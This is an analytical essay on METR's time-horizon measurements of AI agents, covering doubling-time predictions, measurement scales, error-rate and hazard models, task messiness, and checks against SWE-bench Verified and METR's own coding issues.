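Predictions from the three TH1.1 doubling times differ widely, and enough time has passed to compare them with a later measurement. The starting point is Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A year contains 1.9 doublings at 196 days each, 2.8 at 131 days, and 4.1 at 89 days.

| Doubling time | Prediction for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 18 hours |
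| 131 days | 35 hours |
| 89 days | 86 hours |

Faisal reports a horizon of one work week, roughly 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. That is eight times the starting figure, or three doublings in slightly less than a year. The trend since 2023 gave the closest prediction. The long-run trend gave less than half the measured horizon, and the trend since 2024 gave more than twice the measured horizon.

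The result is also evidence against a single jump at o3. On TH1.1, o3 had a horizon of two hours in April 2025. If horizons had gone back to doubling every 196 days after that, they would not have reached 40 hours until August 2027.

The two figures come from different versions of METR's measurement, the five hours from TH1.1 and the 40 hours from TH2. The earlier move from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the move to TH2 raised GPT-6 Astra's horizon by as much, the comparable TH1.1 figure would be 26 hours, about midway between the two slower predictions. If it lowered the horizon by the same factor, the comparable figure would be 62 hours, and the 89-day trend's prediction would be the closest. The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to about 12.

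The doubling time also depends on the starting model. The November figure implies a doubling about every five months when measured from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is slower than the pace measured from Opus 4.5, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 had an even wider interval, so the difference does not establish a slowdown during 2026.

Cotra's forecasts are another way to judge the result, because they combined the trends with Cotra's other knowledge. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed over 100 hours. The November measurement, made about six weeks before the end of the year, was at the high end of the January forecast and far below the March guess.

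The check therefore favours a faster slope since 2023 or 2024 over a single exponential with a seven-month doubling time. The long-run trend could still be right, but only if TH2 overstates horizons by more than a factor of two relative to TH1.1, which is a larger shift than any METR reported between its first two suites for a recent model. The check shows no sign of the further acceleration during 2026 that would be expected if growth had already become much faster than exponential.

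### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) provides evidence from one AI company of a further acceleration. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

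The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the central estimate in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

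In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could account for the public models alone. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz thinks this explanation no longer works when internal models, which the public can't use, are included.

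METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with AI research, although it thought other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research, each generation of models can shorten the wait for the next, which is one of the main ways growth could become faster than exponential. A single change of rate is weak evidence for this, because a one-time switch from one exponential rate to a faster one would look the same.

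Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using the details to speed up their own work. METR said it could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

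The time horizons of public models do not show an acceleration of this size. A steady rise on the ECI corresponds roughly to exponential growth in horizons, so if the relationship between the two scales stayed the same, progress 1.9 times as fast would cut the doubling time from 131 days to 69. Horizons would then have grown from five hours in November 2025 to about 200 hours a year later, but METR measured roughly 40 hours. Speeding up the 89-day trend by the same factor would have produced a horizon of about 1,100 hours.

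The comparison is loose, since GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model and the Anthropic estimate includes unreleased models. The two scales may also no longer correspond. But Epoch AI's own index, which covers public models from many developers, had risen steadily since September 2024. If the pace of progress did double after October 2025, it did so mainly at Anthropic, and partly in models that METR's public chart doesn't include.

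## What the vertical axis measures

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, while time horizons have doubled every few months. Both scales describe much the same models, so most of the difference in shape comes from the units. If one scale is two raised to the power of another, gaining one point a year on the second means doubling every year on the first. Exponential growth in a quantity such as hours of human work therefore does not necessarily mean that AI capability is growing exponentially.

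### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so the winner may have been a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up an hour ahead of everyone else. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal differences between the numbers stand for equal differences in the real thing, so 1900 to 1950 is as long as 1950 to 2000. But the year 2000 is not twice as late as the year 1000, because the calendar's zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as hours of work, has equal intervals and a true zero, so eight hours is twice as much work time as four.

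Ranking one model above another requires only an ordinal scale. Claiming that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the gains of two periods. Claiming that models are twice as capable as last year requires a ratio scale.

Some critics of the charts argue that AI capability has no interval scale, so nobody can say whether it grows exponentially. Their first premise is that a test score and the ability behind it are different things. A pupil who spells 80 out of 100 words correctly is probably a better speller than one who spells 40, but not twice as good, because the scores depend on how many of the words were easy.

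The second premise is that we can trust a higher score to mean greater ability, but we can't infer how much greater from the difference in scores. Going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark might be trivial, or it might be harder than getting from 0% to 90%.

According to the third premise, the more sophisticated scales merely assume that their intervals are equal. Time horizons are measured in the time people need for a task, which rises very steeply with difficulty. Psychologists often model completion times on a logarithmic scale, on which a more able person needs a constant fraction of a less able person's time. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, and few people would call the maintainers five to 18 times as capable. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, the horizon of an AI that improves at a steady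 rate will grow exponentially because of how human completion times increase with difficulty.

The critics conclude that one can rescale the axis in any way that keeps values in the same order, and so turn an exponential into a straight line. They point out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, three months later, had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that single update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI.

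This argument works against treating hours as an amount of intelligence, but it is much weaker against claims about the hours themselves. Task length has a true zero whatever one thinks about capability, and it matters to someone deciding which jobs to give an agent, as long as the jobs resemble METR's tasks. A scale can also be useful for forecasting without matching "true" capability. The trend since 2023 came close to predicting the horizon METR measured in November 2026.

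Some findings hold on any vertical axis that preserves order. If progress stopped completely, the curve would be flat on any such axis. Delays in calendar time also stay the same. If agents reach a certain horizon on tidy tasks one January and the same horizon on messy tasks the next January, the delay is 12 months however the axis is stretched, because stretching moves both curves together. We can therefore find out whether that delay is growing without an interval scale for capability, as long as human times mean the same thing on both kinds of task.

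### How small errors limit long tasks

A simple calculation gives one reason for task length to grow exponentially. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent fails each step with probability e, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − e)

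For small e, this is close to −ln q / e, so halving the failure rate doubles the length.

| Failure rate per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 89 steps | 78% |
| 0.125% | 554 steps | 178 steps | 88% |

The agent gets 99% of steps right in the first row and 99.875% in the last. That is an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the agent can do tasks eight times as long.

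The calculation doesn't fully explain the exponential, because it assumes that the failure rate falls by a constant proportion in each period. If the rate started at 1% and instead fell by a constant amount, such as 0.1 percentage points every four months, it would reach zero after 40 months. The horizon would then follow the hyperbolic curve that fitted METR's data badly.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect proportional falls in the error rate. A language model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Loss falls as a power of training compute, C, so that L = A × C^(−α). If an answer takes T tokens and all of them have to be right, the chance of a correct answer is about e^(−LT), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. When errors are rare, the error rate is about L × T. Halving the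 error rate therefore means halving the loss, which always takes the same multiple of compute, roughly 90-fold under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used estimate of how loss depends on compute. Exponential growth in compute thus produces an exponential fall in errors.

But this mechanism alone is far too slow to explain METR's chart. Three doublings of the horizon in a year would take 90 × 90 × 90, or about 729,000, times as much compute, and nobody's compute grows nearly that fast. Developers must have found ways to make agents fail less that require less compute.

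One possibility is that agents have become better at repairing their mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps end in failure, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. If it learns to repair 19 in 20, the horizon doubles, even though the agent errs as often as before. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so much of the work is noticing and repairing errors. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

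### Bounded and unbounded measures

Each halving of the failure rate doubles the 50% horizon but adds less to the table's last column than the halving before it (24 percentage points, then 17, then 10). The same agent's progress would therefore seem to be running out to someone who follows a fixed benchmark, but exponential to someone who follows horizons.

Fogelson and colleagues study this difference to see whether models trained on a small fixed budget will catch up with models whose budgets grow exponentially. Both kinds benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that the performance gap shrinks to zero on a measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, as long as more compute never lowers performance. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. They class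 time horizon as a measure on which the gap lasts.

Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do at a tolerable error rate. Suppose a cheap agent halves its failure rate every year and an expensive one every six months, both starting from 1% per step. After four years, the cheap agent succeeds at 94% of 100-step tasks and the expensive one at 99.6%, so the first engineer has little reason to pay more. The second engineer has more reason to, because the expensive agent's horizon is 16 times as long.

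Neither measure is the correct one in general. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about AI misbehaviour. The share of tests in which a model misbehaves cannot exceed 100%, but the expected harm can keep growing if more capable models do more damage each time. In the dispute about METR's chart, a flattening benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown, and a growing horizon matters most to people who need agents to do long tasks without help.

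### Whether agents have a half-life

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. Each agent would have a half-life, like a radioactive element. An agent that completed half of all two-hour tasks would complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Ord found that this explained METR's original data well.

A constant failure rate also implies that the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon, however good the agent is. For GPT-5, tdo reported a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. If GPT-5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. For o3, the reported horizons were one hour and 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6.

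So success falls off more gradually with task length than a half-life implies. One explanation is that agents fail less often as they get further into a task, perhaps because the early steps include choosing an approach. Analysts describe this with a Weibull curve, on which the chance of success at a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits by Hamilton that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a κ of about 0.67.

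Ord retracted the hypothesis in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that their failure rates fall as a task goes on. This makes a large difference on long tasks. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate succeeds 6% of the time, while one with a falling failure rate (κ = 0.67) succeeds about 17% of the time.

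However, the same gradual curve can appear even if an agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. Averaged over all tasks, the 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The average failure rate falls from 1.2% a minute at the start to 0.3% after two hours, because by then the agent has failed most of the hard tasks and nearly all the tasks that remain are easy.

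Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly. Suitable mixtures of tasks in which the failure rate rises during each task can do the same. GPT-5 and o3 both meet the condition, so their curves are no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks.

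METR's results for GPT-5 are direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six independent runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them.

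Repeated runs can also help separate the explanations. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, two runs are as likely to both survive 30 minutes as one run is to survive an hour. By the same logic, the 50% horizon for four runs all succeeding should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's framework, that corresponds to a κ within tasks of about 1.6, which would mean that failure rates rise as an agent works, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

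Even this assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on a small scale by giving an open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple arithmetic at two lengths, with the first 24 steps identical. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. A second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Small models doing arithmetic are very different from METR's agents, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt the assumption.

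It is therefore unknown whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. The answer affects how much the horizon lengthens when failures become less frequent, but not whether proportional improvement gives exponential growth. In Zhao's framework, halving the failure rate at every moment multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), where κ is the shape parameter within tasks. The horizon is multiplied by 2 if the rate is constant (κ = 1), by 2.8 if it falls with κ = 0.67, and by about 1.5 if it rises with κ = 1.6.

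The shape of the curve also matters to anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. If its success rate instead followed a logistic curve as gradual as GPT-5's, its 99% horizon would be less than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to show a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do.

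### Human minutes and difficulty for AI

METR's logistic fit treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this in October 2026, using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They used item-response theory, a set of statistical methods common in educational testing. It estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, based on which questions each test-taker answered correctly.

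In the main statistical model, the logarithm of an agent's odds of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Difficulty depends on how long the task takes a human, through a flexible curve (a spline) that can bend but not slope downwards. All 26 AI models share this curve. The statistical model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and related tasks to be harder or easier as a group.

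The resulting curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time axis, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models, so doubling the human time adds less difficulty there than elsewhere, although METR's chart shows every doubling as the same height.

Fithian distinguishes two conditions for a meaningful time axis. Human time has to predict which tasks an AI will fail, and a given multiple of human time has to mean about the same thing anywhere on the axis. METR's suite does well on the first condition overall, but badly on both for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. The analysis assumes, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound.

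Fithian and Nguyen also plotted each model's estimated ability without using the spline to convert it into minutes. After a simple rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The match was closer than that of the study's own corrected horizons. METR's horizons therefore behave like a general score on the suite, expressed in hours.

This supports part of the critics' case, because converting ability into time produces the exponential. But ability itself has risen steadily, so errors in the conversion did not create the upward trend. The units of ability are also equal in one sense, since each additional unit multiplies an agent's odds of passing by the same factor on every METR task. Critics can still reply that passing these tasks is not the same as being good at the work.

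The longest tasks in this analysis take about 30 hours, and the nearly straight relationship may not continue beyond them. Fithian draws a hypothetical curve with another flat stretch among longer tasks. If there is one between, say, 40 and 200 hours, agents will cross it quickly and their horizons will appear to jump. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect. METR's standard fit would not reveal either kind of stretch, and agents have now reached this range.

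### The straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI also comes from item-response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability C scores σ(a × (C − D)) on a benchmark, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates models. METR's logistic curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. METR then converts the logarithm of the horizon into hours, which Epoch AI can't do with C because it has no human times.

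A line that rises 14 points a year is thus no evidence against exponential horizons. If Epoch AI plotted 2^(C/5) instead of C, its straight line would become an exponential that doubles every 4.3 months. The five is arbitrary, but so are the zero and the size of a point on the ECI, so it makes no sense to call a model with 150 points 50% more capable than one with 100.

Treating each point on the index as an equal gain assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives the index better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. Better margins of error make a three-point difference easier to trust, but they can't show that three points near the top of the scale represent the same gain as three near the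 bottom.

The spacing matters most for the bend in 2024, when the ECI and METR's horizons both began to rise faster. Critics argue that this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the tests changed too. Many of the newer benchmarks in the ECI require several steps of reasoning, and METR's suite combines one-step tasks of a few seconds with much longer ones. Multi-step tasks separate models more sharply. If a model's success on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. A statistical method that doesn't fully correct for this will show faster progress once models reach the multi-step tests, even if their underlying improvement is steady.

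This could explain some of the bend, and it fits Epoch AI's finding that WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such join, showed no acceleration. It explains METR's chart less well, because the one-step tasks there take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023, a year before the faster trend began.

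## Messy tasks within the time-horizon suite

Kwa, West and colleagues used METR's own task suite to test whether AI was improving more slowly on messy work than on tidy work. They rated the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, split them into a messier and a tidier group, and compared how quickly successive models improved on each.

### The 16 factors

In this analysis, a task's messiness score is how many of 16 listed features it has. METR chose features that it expected to make real work systematically harder than its own tasks and to affect how well agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher judged which features each task had.

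Four of the features make it hard to know what counts as success. A task gets a point if a program can't do all of the grading, if the instructions leave the agent unsure what the grader values, or if the agent can't easily check its answer as it works. It also gets a point if an agent could meet the stated conditions and still produce something useless, provided the grader checks for that. METR gives the example of training a small language model to a certain accuracy. A model that takes a minute to produce each token could hit the target but would be too slow to be useful.

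Three features make mistakes more serious. The agent may depend on a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses, it may be unable to return to the starting state, or there may be a more than 20% chance that a fairly weak professional would do permanent damage in the first half of the work. Two of METR's tasks, both among the hardest in the suite for their length, ask the agent to work out a hidden function when every test carries a penalty.

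Another four factors come from the task's environment. The environment may change while the agent does nothing, an opponent may exploit weak play, the agent may have to coordinate several things in real time, or it may be hard to tell what the agent's own actions have caused. METR's example of the last is speeding up a computer network that sometimes fails. A failure after a change could come from the change, from heavier traffic or from chance.

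A task gets one point if it comes from real life and METR hasn't simplified it, one if the agent has to find information, and one if an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty. For example, one RE-Bench task is to build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation.

The remaining two are about agents changing themselves, either by modifying their own code and tools or by making themselves permanently better at a wide range of tasks. Few ordinary jobs involve either.

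### Scoring two tasks

In one HCAST task, which takes people 56 minutes, the agent has to convert data from one format to another by working out the rules from example files and writing a script to apply them. It can test the script on the examples and start again after a mistake, and nothing changes while it works. A generous rater might give the task one point for messiness, because converting data is work that people really do.

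By contrast, an engineer at an online shop might have to find out why the checkout sometimes fails, and fix it while customers keep buying. The problem comes from real work, and the engineer has to search logs, question colleagues and coordinate with support staff throughout. Traffic keeps changing, so a new failure could be due to the fix, the payment company or a busy hour. A bad change could charge customers twice, and nobody can reset a live shop to its earlier state. No test shows that an occasional fault has gone for good. A manager will judge the result without having said how much slower the checkout may become, and will object if the engineer stops the errors by switching off a payment method.

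| Features | Possible points | Data conversion | Checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear success | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Expensive mistakes | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Changing surroundings | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Origin and missing knowledge | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agents changing themselves | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 1 | 11 |

These scores are judgement calls, and another rater could easily differ by two or three points. The gap is much larger than that.

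The average HCAST or RE-Bench task scores 3.2 for messiness, and none scores above 8. METR thinks that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Some of the features rarely occur because of how METR built the suite. For example, a program grades every task, and no task requires the agent to work with people or other agents. The "messier" group is therefore messier than the rest of the suite, but still less messy than ordinary work such as fixing a live website.

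### How messiness affected success

Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so a simple comparison of success rates would mix the two effects. Kwa, West and colleagues first predicted each agent's success from the task's length, then checked whether messiness explained the difference between the prediction and the result. On HCAST tasks, each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8.1%. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.25).

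The paper defines the difference both as a subtraction and as a proportion, so an agent with a predicted success rate of 50% might fall to 42% by the first definition or 46% by the second. METR's logistic curve converts either fall into time. With β = 0.6, as in the made-up agent used earlier, the curve gives a success rate of 42% for a task about 1.5 times as long and 46% for one 1.2 times as long. If time horizons double every four months, each point of messiness therefore sets agents back one or two months. The ten points between the data conversion and the checkout would set them back 11 to 22 months, if the relationship held that far beyond the tasks METR rated.

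METR warns that this probably exaggerates the effect of messiness in general. It chose the features partly because it had seen the agents of the time struggle with them, so the list reflects those agents' weaknesses and may match the weaknesses of later agents less well.

One experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 50% of its attempts instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report name given in the question, which didn't quite match the report's actual name, and then guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

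### Progress on messier and tidier tasks

The comparison over time covers models from GPT-4 to o3 and o4-mini, between January 2023 and May 2025. Older models aren't useful for this comparison because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 completed none of the messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and less messy groups. Kwa, West and colleagues found no sign of a plateau, or of much slower progress, on the messier tasks.

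The transcripts suggest why agents might improve on both kinds of task. METR staff sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by o1 according to what went wrong. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in two. An agent that notices a failed action and tries something else will do better on almost any task. However, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, often submitting an answer without checking it. That is a serious weakness when the task offers no feedback. The comparison is imperfect, though, because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

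### Witkin's objection

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR led with the wrong chart. Witkin reads the graph for the messier half of the tasks as showing that no model had a success rate above 30%. METR had said that the messiness features capture differences between its tasks and hard real-world ones. Witkin therefore thinks there was a strong case for making the messier half "METR's topline result", though it would have attracted far less attention.

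METR did not comment on the essay before it appeared, but its 2025 paper addresses this kind of criticism. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assuming a doubling time of 218 days, the paper predicts that agents will reach a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1. If the true horizon were half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. By this reasoning, lower performance on messy tasks matters little to forecasts, because METR saw no slower improvement on them.

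Witkin is right to criticize the headline, because "tasks that take people an hour" sounds like an hour of somebody's job. Few people who shared the chart mentioned that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In the FAQ on its time-horizons page, METR itself now calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work.

The 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks reflects task length as well as messiness. On messy tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points, so it must have ended at 40% or more. The rate for the whole messier half is lower because that half contains more long tasks, which agents mostly failed whether they were messy or not.

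METR's reply depends on the slope being the same for messy work, and its most direct evidence for this is the two-way split. One of the paper's main authors later wrote for METR that the data "are insufficient to do some secondary and subset analyses". The author didn't say which analyses, but the split, which compares two parts of a small suite, is an obvious candidate.

In the comments on Transformer, Witkin went further and said that the chart should not change anyone's view of how fast AI is improving, because it is too noisy. This is too strong for tidy software tasks, where ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time, but closer to the truth for messy ones.

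### Whether equal gains mean equal slopes

The number of time-horizon doublings needed to gain 40 percentage points depends on the starting success rate. METR's logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so climbing from 5% to 45% takes more doublings than climbing from 40% to 80%. The table applies the curve to made-up success rates on tasks of one fixed length over the 28 months of METR's comparison.

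| | Start | End | Doublings of the horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks, β = 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 3.0 | 9 months |
| Messy tasks, β = 0.6 | 5% | 45% | 4.6 | 6 months |
| Messy tasks, β = 1.2 | 5% | 45% | 2.3 | 12 months |

All three rows show a gain of 40 points. In the second row, the horizon grows faster on messy tasks than on tidy ones. In the third, it grows more slowly, because success on messy tasks falls more sharply as the tasks get longer. METR did not publish separate horizons for the two groups, so its result is compatible with either row. Fithian's finding that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI adds to the uncertainty, since many tasks under an hour fall in that range.

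The comparison is also imprecise because the suite has very few short tasks with a high messiness score. If the messy and tidy groups each had 25 tasks of under an hour, the margin of error on the difference between their gains could be as large as 27 percentage points. METR could then have measured equal gains even if the true gains were 45 points on tidy tasks and 20 on messy ones. Many of the tasks also belong to families of similar tasks, which further reduces the effective sample size.

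The comparison also covers too narrow a range of messiness scores. The tasks average 3.2 points and none scores above eight, so the two groups probably differ by only a few points on average. If each point of messiness slows progress slightly, the effect could be too small to detect in METR's data but large for a task that scores 11.

The results are good evidence that agents were making some progress on messy tasks as well as clean ones, but they can't show that agents' progress on the checkout engineer's work follows the same exponential as the chart.

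### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the split for TH1.1 or for the models of late 2025 and early 2026. METR's FAQ, on a page with updates up to May 2026, still relied on the original paper for agents' performance on messy tasks. The models in that paper had horizons of up to two hours, and developers have since done far more reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. If that training has opened a gap between tidy and messy work, most of the gap would have appeared after METR's comparison.

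In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

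METR's list describes those kinds of difficulty, so they were still present a year after the original study. One model is not enough to tell whether the gap had grown or shrunk.

Messiness also affects the time horizon measured on the whole suite. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) lists the choice of tasks as a major source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Tasks vary in messiness and topic, and the results depend heavily on which types are common at a given length. If METR had added only tidy tasks at the long end, it would probably have measured longer horizons for the best agents. TH2's tasks are more open-ended, so a new comparison using them could cover a wider range of messiness.

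### SWE-bench Verified

Kwa, West and colleagues also checked whether their trend held on problems they had not written. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which they found a doubling time of about 70 days, they used published results for six models:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
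| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon doubled 2.2 times on METR's tasks and 5.4 times on SWE-bench Verified. Progress appears to have been more than twice as fast on the more realistic SWE-bench problems.

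Most of this difference could come from the annotators underestimating how long easy problems take. They estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and METR counted each problem in their shortest category as 3.9 minutes of work. METR's contractors, who had no such preparation, averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried, about eight times as long. In the one-to-four-hour category, the contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the 120 that METR had assigned. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's horizon by eight gives nearly seven minutes, about the same as its horizon on METR's own tasks.

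SWE-bench Verified is also a weak test of messiness. Its problems come from real projects, but it includes only those that are well specified and that a program can check. These two requirements remove most of what makes success unclear. Agents' results on it show rapid improvement on bugs that METR had not invented, but not on messy work.

### METR's own coding issues

For a more realistic check, METR took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories and split one into two. Staff needed this work done anyway, and METR did not limit its choice to issues that a program could check. The code's maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's. A solution scored 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

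| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

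Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the four issues that both groups tried. The low end of that range is an underestimate, because the contractor who spent 113 minutes on issue 8 scored only 0.25 and so hadn't finished.

An agent's expected success rate depends heavily on which human time is used. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and β = 0.6 again, o1 should succeed on those four issues about 80% of the time based on the maintainers' times, but only about a third of the time based on the contractors'. Its average score was 0.43, which is much closer to the second prediction.

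That mildly supports METR's chart. But the check used only six tasks and three models released within about seven months of each other, so it tests the chart's level and provides no evidence about its slope.

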